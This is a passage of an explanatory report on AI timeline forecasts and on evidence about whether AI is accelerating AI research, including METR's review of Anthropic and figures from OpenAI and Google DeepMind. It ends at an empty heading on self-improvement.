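In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028, the date reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

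This forecast depends less on the level of uplift chosen as the threshold for an automated coder than on how quickly uplift doubles. The group's full model puts uplift at 32 when the automated coder arrives, and using that threshold delays the date by only about three and a half months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for an unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. The method's weakness is that much of the evidence on uplift comes from employees' reports of their own productivity.

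### Extrapolating automation and research taste

An automated coder may still be poor at choosing experiments. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues therefore used other trends to forecast the superhuman AI researcher. One came from Anthropic's graph of the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation. Extending the lines gives a forecast of late 2027. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, in which case the lines would flatten before reaching the top.

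Another method extrapolates research taste. It places AI on a scale of human researchers, from the median to the best, and assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration. Lifland estimated in August that a top researcher's taste is about four times as valuable as a median researcher's. The method gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in such estimates. These dates are early entirely because of how fast AI has improved recently.

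Preliminary results from P-Zero Research indicate that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's researchers were less impressed when they judged work without checkable answers. The 2027 dates are plausible if taste on checkable problems carries over to the rest of research. Otherwise, the extrapolation starts from too high an estimate of current AI ability.

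### How the AI Futures Model combines the inputs

The AI Futures Model links these trends through effective compute. It starts with projections of chips and research staff, which determine how quickly training computation and software efficiency grow. Higher effective compute makes AI more capable, so it does more of the coding and chooses better experiments. Software then improves faster, which raises effective compute again.

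The supply of chips is therefore a basic input. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the August version of the model still used projections from the previous December. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the model, had since come to expect more investment in AI, so the projections may be too low.

The model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. Suppose a developer's training computation grows 2.5-fold a year and its software efficiency threefold. If training computation then stopped growing while software efficiency kept growing at the same rate, ECI would rise a little more than half as fast as before. But software progress would probably slow too, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

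The model's date for the automated coder depends on how much effective compute such a coder requires. The August version makes three estimates of this, based on the time horizon, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the authors guess how much a company would be earning by the time it had an automated coder. The three estimates gave very similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

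Forecasters run the model many times with different values because nobody knows the right ones, and the spread of arrival dates becomes the forecast. Small changes in assumptions can shift the forecast a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, in significant part because the group assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

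METR's report on Anthropic cast doubt on that assumption. METR had estimated the company's speed-up at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This is a bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, since faster employees still have to share the same chips. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest in the group, the model's probability of such a speed-up by November had been below 4%.

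The authors then discarded every run that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the authors also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because this ruled out many of the runs with the fastest growth.

| Method | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift, August 2026 | Automated coder | May 2028 |
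| Research taste | Superhuman AI researcher | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift for all research staff | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Superhuman AI researcher | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per ECI point | Superhuman AI researcher | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if software alone can drive runaway progress | Superhuman AI researcher | Some time in 2027 |
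| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | Superhuman AI researcher | Median February 2027 |

The November results are less independent than they look in the table. Several depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic, on the company's own surveys or on its automation graph, so an error about Anthropic could shift many of the dates together. Such an error is hard to check for. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

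Tadepalli suggests one such interpretation. He thinks that more computation for *experiments* probably contributed to the acceleration, although METR had largely ruled out faster growth in *training* computation as the cause. If so, AI's share would be smaller than 80%, and the authors would have kept the wrong runs.

Discarding runs also works only if the model is basically sound. When fewer than 4% of runs match an observation, the world may have followed one of the model's unlikely paths, or the model may be wrong about how AI speeds up research. If the model is wrong, the surviving runs may match November's speed-up for the wrong reasons and predict poorly what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error and reached no strong conclusions.

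## How well have past forecasts done?

The founders of AI research expected quick success. The proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name, suggested that a well-chosen group could make significant progress in a single summer on at least one of a set of problems that included language, abstraction and self-improvement. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from that.

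Famous people still make predictions that come due too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of them, and by August 2026 five had come due. One was right: AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four were wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
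- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code that year.

But the site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is a poor guide to forecasts in general.

Academic researchers have had to move their long-range forecasts earlier. In the survey by Grace and her colleagues, the date for machines that beat humans at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier, before the release of ChatGPT. The date for automating every occupation fell from 2164 to 2116. Researchers did better on nearer milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back six years later at the 2016 survey, in which 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 specific achievements, and judged their predictions "just right" on the whole.

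### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

The most recent scoring covers forecasts made since early 2025. In March 2025, Todd argued in an article that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. In October 2026, he checked other people's forecasts and his own, including formal ones he had made after joining the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
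|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
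| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: median about 2054 | September 2026 |

(Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

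Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Almost everyone was wrong about mathematics, including Todd, who had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthroughs, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

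Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

Company leaders, by contrast, mostly expected progress slightly too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Anthropic made a much bolder forecast, predicting AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this would be clearly falsified by mid-2027. It expected AI to be speeding up research engineering inside the leading companies about twofold by early 2027. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall progress has already doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, then this more cautious forecast was too low as well.

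Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had treated it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%.

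The first reason also limits what we can conclude from the table, because its six rows are closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones. One acceleration raised scores in mathematics and programming, and probably revenue too, so a forecaster who missed it was bound to be wrong on several questions at once.

### How *AI 2027* has measured up

*AI 2027* contained dozens of checkable claims. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated how fast reality was moving relative to each numerical prediction. Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted.

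That figure depends on how they averaged. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, so a category with few predictions counted as much as one with many. The results ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse indicator. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. By then they had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may account for some of the improvement.

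The results varied a lot between categories:

- **Programming tests.** The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
- **Time horizons.** Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's forecasting model at *AI 2027* speed. Against the curve that the group had originally published, which contained an error, it was 0.66.
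- **Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- **Politics and opinion.** The scenario's China had consolidated its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The authors' biggest numerical miss was on how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns.

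Uplift in AI research got the worst grade, 17%. A writer at Second Thoughts, a newsletter, argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, since the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they now thought AI had been less useful in early 2025 than they had assumed, which lowered the whole line but left its slope much the same. They also pointed out that nobody can observe uplift directly. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate for Anthropic that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. A measure that can go from far behind to well ahead in nine months is too uncertain to count for much in a grade, however important it is.

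*Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", so the forecasters would have expected real progress to be slower. Mid-2027, the middle of the scenario's leap in capability, was 27 months away at publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 36 months to reach that point, which would be in spring 2028. That matches Kokotajlo's median at the time. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

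### Medians that moved later, then earlier

The same group has since published changes to its forecasts. The table shows the medians for AGI from its two best-documented forecasters, who define AGI as top-expert-dominating AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | No very large jumps in capability (Kokotajlo); errors in the group's model and evidence that AI could slow programmers down (Lifland) |
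| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events running behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo); early results from a new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, for which Lifland made his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
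| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for the group) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for the group) | METR's report on Anthropic |

In August 2025 the forecast moved to a later date, and Kokotajlo pointed to Ryan Greenblatt's reasoning to explain why. Greenblatt had thought it possible that much larger training runs would bring an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Progress was still somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not that fast.

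In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues cited METR's updated measurements and several new models that had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still predicted even earlier dates, and mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

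The figures before and after August are not strictly comparable. Until then, the authors had never agreed whether their dates should allow for governments or companies slowing development, and some had allowed for this while others had not. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That change alone would bring the date forward for any author who had allowed for a slowdown.

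These revisions are much smaller than the earlier ones. The AI Futures Project lists Lifland's median for AGI as 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022 and 2038 at the start of 2024. Over four years, he went from expecting AGI in about forty years to expecting it in six.

### What does short-run accuracy prove?

Whether forecasters look too cautious or too excited depends heavily on what they are asked. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, analysed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of research publication and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

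Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through a newsletter and social media. They predicted benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 81% actual). They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

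Survey participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. So a good record over one year did not show whose long-range view to trust. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example of why. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as Lifland does and still, like Erdil, put AGI decades away, because they think the scores mean less.

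In Naam's comparison, the time horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have measured on their own research work. Even allowing for the comparison's weaknesses, the same scenario can be close to schedule on a test but far from it on the work the test is supposed to represent.

A post on Second Thoughts made the broader point that people who expect an explosion of AI progress and people who expect something slower and messier make similar predictions for the period before AGI is close. Lifland objected that useful evidence will appear before then, though it will need careful interpretation. Both could be right. The forecasts tested so far mostly concern what happens while people still do the research. There is no track record for forecasting what happens once AI does it, and the 2027 dates depend on that.

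### Did forecasters overreact in November?

Tadepalli thinks so. He calls people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric" and describes some who said it made them feel physically ill. As evidence on the other side, he cites Google DeepMind, which many observers, himself included, had written off because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to pull further ahead. DeepMind's public models have since largely caught up, although its own figures show less automation of research than METR described at Anthropic. He grants that there is probably still a gap between the companies' unreleased models.

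Mowshowitz also worries about overreaction, but he thinks most of the changes came from people correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, but these people needed METR to confirm it.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. She set her estimate only slightly above the long-run trend because, like Todd, she was unsure that the recent speed-up would last. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, and by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person a working week.

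But the AI Futures Project's own history partly supports Tadepalli. During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median to a date almost three years later, largely because of several months of unremarkable progress, and then moved it back within a year. If he read too much into a short stretch of data the first time, he may have done so the second time as well. The group was already moving toward earlier dates in April and August, before METR's report, so the direction of the change did not depend on that one source, although the size of the November step mostly did.

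## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google, but their models may not be improving faster as a result, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait weeks for the result. The best evidence about the overall pace comes from three developers and is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. OpenAI instead measured which research tasks its agents can finish.

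### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine its internal data, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's scores for them.

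Most of METR's team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and a gradable result. METR also considered speedups of 1.3 times and 3 times plausible. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

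The public part of the case rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes uncertainty from METR's choices in the analysis, such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Based on the benchmark scores alone, the speed-up could be very small. Anthropic also progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it should.

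When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### One jump or a faster pace?

A developer's scores can rise quickly for a while without a lasting change of pace if it releases one unusually strong model and then goes on improving at the old rate. On a graph, this appears as a step rather than a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with the step at Claude Mythos, its largest family of models. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.) He thinks the unreleased models rule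 this out because they continue along the steeper line. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

There may have been both a jump and a steeper slope. The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph under several assumptions in *dprkay's Shortform*. With a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if researchers took ten weeks to start benefiting from the new model. dprkay suspects that METR is right about the current pace but that the figure was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. The graph includes few models and their error bars are wide, so it is hard to tell which of these accounts is right.

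### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic blacked out, leaving only the words "redacted non-AI factor".

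AI still mostly helps human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasizes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that finding either.

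Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he largely agreed with the findings and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though he could not say exactly by how much. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR says much of the redacted evidence is ambiguous.

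The assessment had other limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work. METR also criticised redactions while acknowledging that it could lose access to companies in future for doing so, which is some reason to trust the rest of its account.

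### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which it commits itself to safety measures, treats a doubling of progress as a warning sign. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version. Anthropic reaches the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when two things are true:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
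- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computation or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

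METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It said this in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk there, so the statement is weaker evidence than a finding that Anthropic had met the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

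METR's estimate doesn't quite settle that. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI helped much, while METR's is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly for part of that period, progress could be twice METR's baseline without being twice the policy's. The policy also concerns overall capabilities, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

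### Why twice the progress takes much more than twice the labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra derives this in three steps.

The first step is to separate software from chips, because researchers raise effective compute by improving software efficiency, not by adding chips. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better software has to supply all the extra progress. At the invented growth rates used earlier, computation grows 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, a rise of 7.5 × 7.5, or about 56-fold. Computation still supplies a factor of 2.5, so software efficiency has to rise 22.5-fold in a year instead of threefold. That would have taken 2.8 years at the old rate, so software progress has to run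 2.8 times as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computation matter about equally:

speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computation)

With experimental computation on its usual trend, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This gives her range of 4 to 9. The result is very sensitive to how much AI has sped up overall progress, as these figures from the same method and growth rates show:

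| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3 times | 4.7 times | 22 times |

The 1.7 in the second row is the AI Futures Project's estimate of AI's part in the speed-up. METR's plausible range for the whole speed-up is 1.3 to 3, which runs from a substantial productivity gain to a very large one.

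The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, the company could keep up by hiring and adding chips at a steady rate. Hiring can't increase the supply of labour fast enough to sustain a faster pace, so AI's contribution has to keep rising. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the required speed-up is about tenfold, though she calls the number very uncertain.

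She compares a tenfold speed-up to putting each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, so that they read, think and type ten times as fast. She distinguishes this from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people spend much of their time coordinating, and some of their work has to wait for other work to finish. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people.

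### What researchers report about their own speed

Cotra notes that her estimate fits what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji reactions to say how much the best internal model sped up their own work. Their answers in October averaged about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey of staff, concluding that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

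Counts of code have a similar problem. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI makes some code so easy to write that people write programs they otherwise wouldn't have bothered with, and these are worth less than the programs they needed anyway.

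People can also accurately report a large speed-up on some tasks and still gain much less overall. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times faster at tasks that used to fill 60% of the week and doesn't help with the rest. Those tasks now take 5% of the old week, and the others still take 40%. The whole week's work takes 45% as long as before, so the researcher is about 2.2 times faster overall.

Tadepalli suspects something like this lies behind the Slack figures. He wrote his explainer of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, so he could have reported a fivefold speed-up. But that burst of work was not typical of his job. He also suspects that asking for multiples encourages high answers, since few people who say they are 12 times as productive would say they are 1,100% more productive.

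His explainer had used a sevenfold speed-up to account for AI's contribution at Anthropic. He now finds that number hard to believe, because if AI made everyone seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computation, to keep its best models. The 98% fits a rule that a team has to be s² times as large to match one that works s times as fast. Seven squared is 49, so one forty-ninth of the researchers, or about 2%, could match the whole team if they worked seven times as fast.

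OpenAI asked its own staff a version of this question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computation, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed-up of about 1.3. The rule used earlier gives the same figure for doing the work with 60% of the people, since √(1/0.6) is about 1.3. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, speed-ups of this size make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be a little larger.

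However, OpenAI's researchers were estimating the value of the newest models compared with GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out any gains they had already made with GPT-5.2. The survey also covers a different company, and people may find it as hard to imagine losing 40% of their colleagues as to estimate their own speed.

Another reason for caution about low estimates is that Greenblatt's were low too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, puts the speed-up of labour at about 1.55, which was his best guess. At the time, he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected overall progress this year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, which is below METR's central estimate. It is also uncertain how much a speed-up of labour speeds up overall progress. In April,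 Greenblatt guessed that a fourfold speed-up of labour would be enough to make progress 1.75 times as fast, while Cotra's formula requires more than a fivefold speed-up for the same gain.

### Could more chips for experiments explain it?

Tadepalli's strongest objection is that Anthropic may have raised its computing power for experiments above trend, which METR's public report does not rule out. In Greenblatt's model, doubling this computing power relative to trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. In Cotra's formula, the same doubling reduces the labour speed-up needed to double progress from eightfold to fourfold.

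He argues that Anthropic would have been "crazy" not to do this. When researchers produce more ideas worth testing, each extra chip for running experiments becomes more valuable. So he expects computation for experiments to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help with the work does.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a company can't keep doubling the share of its chips that it uses for experiments when each increase takes chips from other uses.

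Tadepalli's explanation does not account for a full doubling either. A 1.24-fold gain from computation and a 1.12-fold gain from AI, the upper figure he derives from OpenAI's survey, multiply to about 1.4. This happens to match METR's estimate with all developers' models included, and it falls within METR's plausible range. But if Anthropic's pace has doubled, either AI contributes much more than OpenAI's survey implies or some other factor is involved. Hiring could be that factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, but hiring explains the acceleration only if it has itself sped up.

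### OpenAI's results, task by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents completed real assignments without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The average covers large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An agent that watches a training run overnight saves somebody a tedious job, but it doesn't help much if the project is waiting for core software that a person still has to write.

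These success rates also depend on which tasks people give the agents. Researchers probably do the tasks they expect an agent to fail themselves, so 46% may overstate how much of the whole job AI can do. As people come to trust the agents, they may hand over harder work, in which case the rise from 23% understates the improvement.

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, and the heaviest users reached about $23,000. Even the median figure is more than most people's salaries, which suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable. But the company pays much less than list price for its own models, and staff who don't see a bill have little reason to economise. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development.

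### Google DeepMind's steady line

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computation and organisational investment.

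A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own and said that people would keep overseeing it.

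Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and Kavukcuoglu partly credited AI for this faster schedule. But a company can release models more often without improving them faster, by offering several versions of the same system at different prices and speeds.

His remarks and the October figures can both be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab might need increasing help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. AI would then be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. The pace may also have picked up after October, or he may have described his company's products too favorably. He gave no new measurement that would help decide between these explanations.

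### How far the evidence agrees

AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google, but only Anthropic's index shows a clear change of pace. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how fast a company is progressing. OpenAI's results suggest this is because some kinds of work are now mostly automatic, while others still delay projects.

The difference between Anthropic and Google could be real, since Anthropic may have stronger internal models or may have reorganised its research around them sooner. The difference could also come from how each company's index works, because the choice of test tasks can determine whether an index shows a doubling. METR's figure of 1.4, which includes all developers, is consistent with both explanations.

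There is good evidence that AI saves researchers at all three companies a great deal of work. There is also reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster since late 2025, although the speedup could be anywhere from slight to threefold. The evidence that AI caused most of that speedup is weaker, because it depends on a judgement by METR that outsiders cannot check. There is no direct evidence so far that AI has doubled the pace of improvement across the whole industry, and Google's October figures are evidence against it.

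## Would automated AI research lead quickly to superintelligence?

With recursive self-improvement, each advance in AI gives a developer more or better researchers. But improvements also get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Estimates differ on which grows faster. I. J. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote that self-improvement would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

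### The loop as an equation

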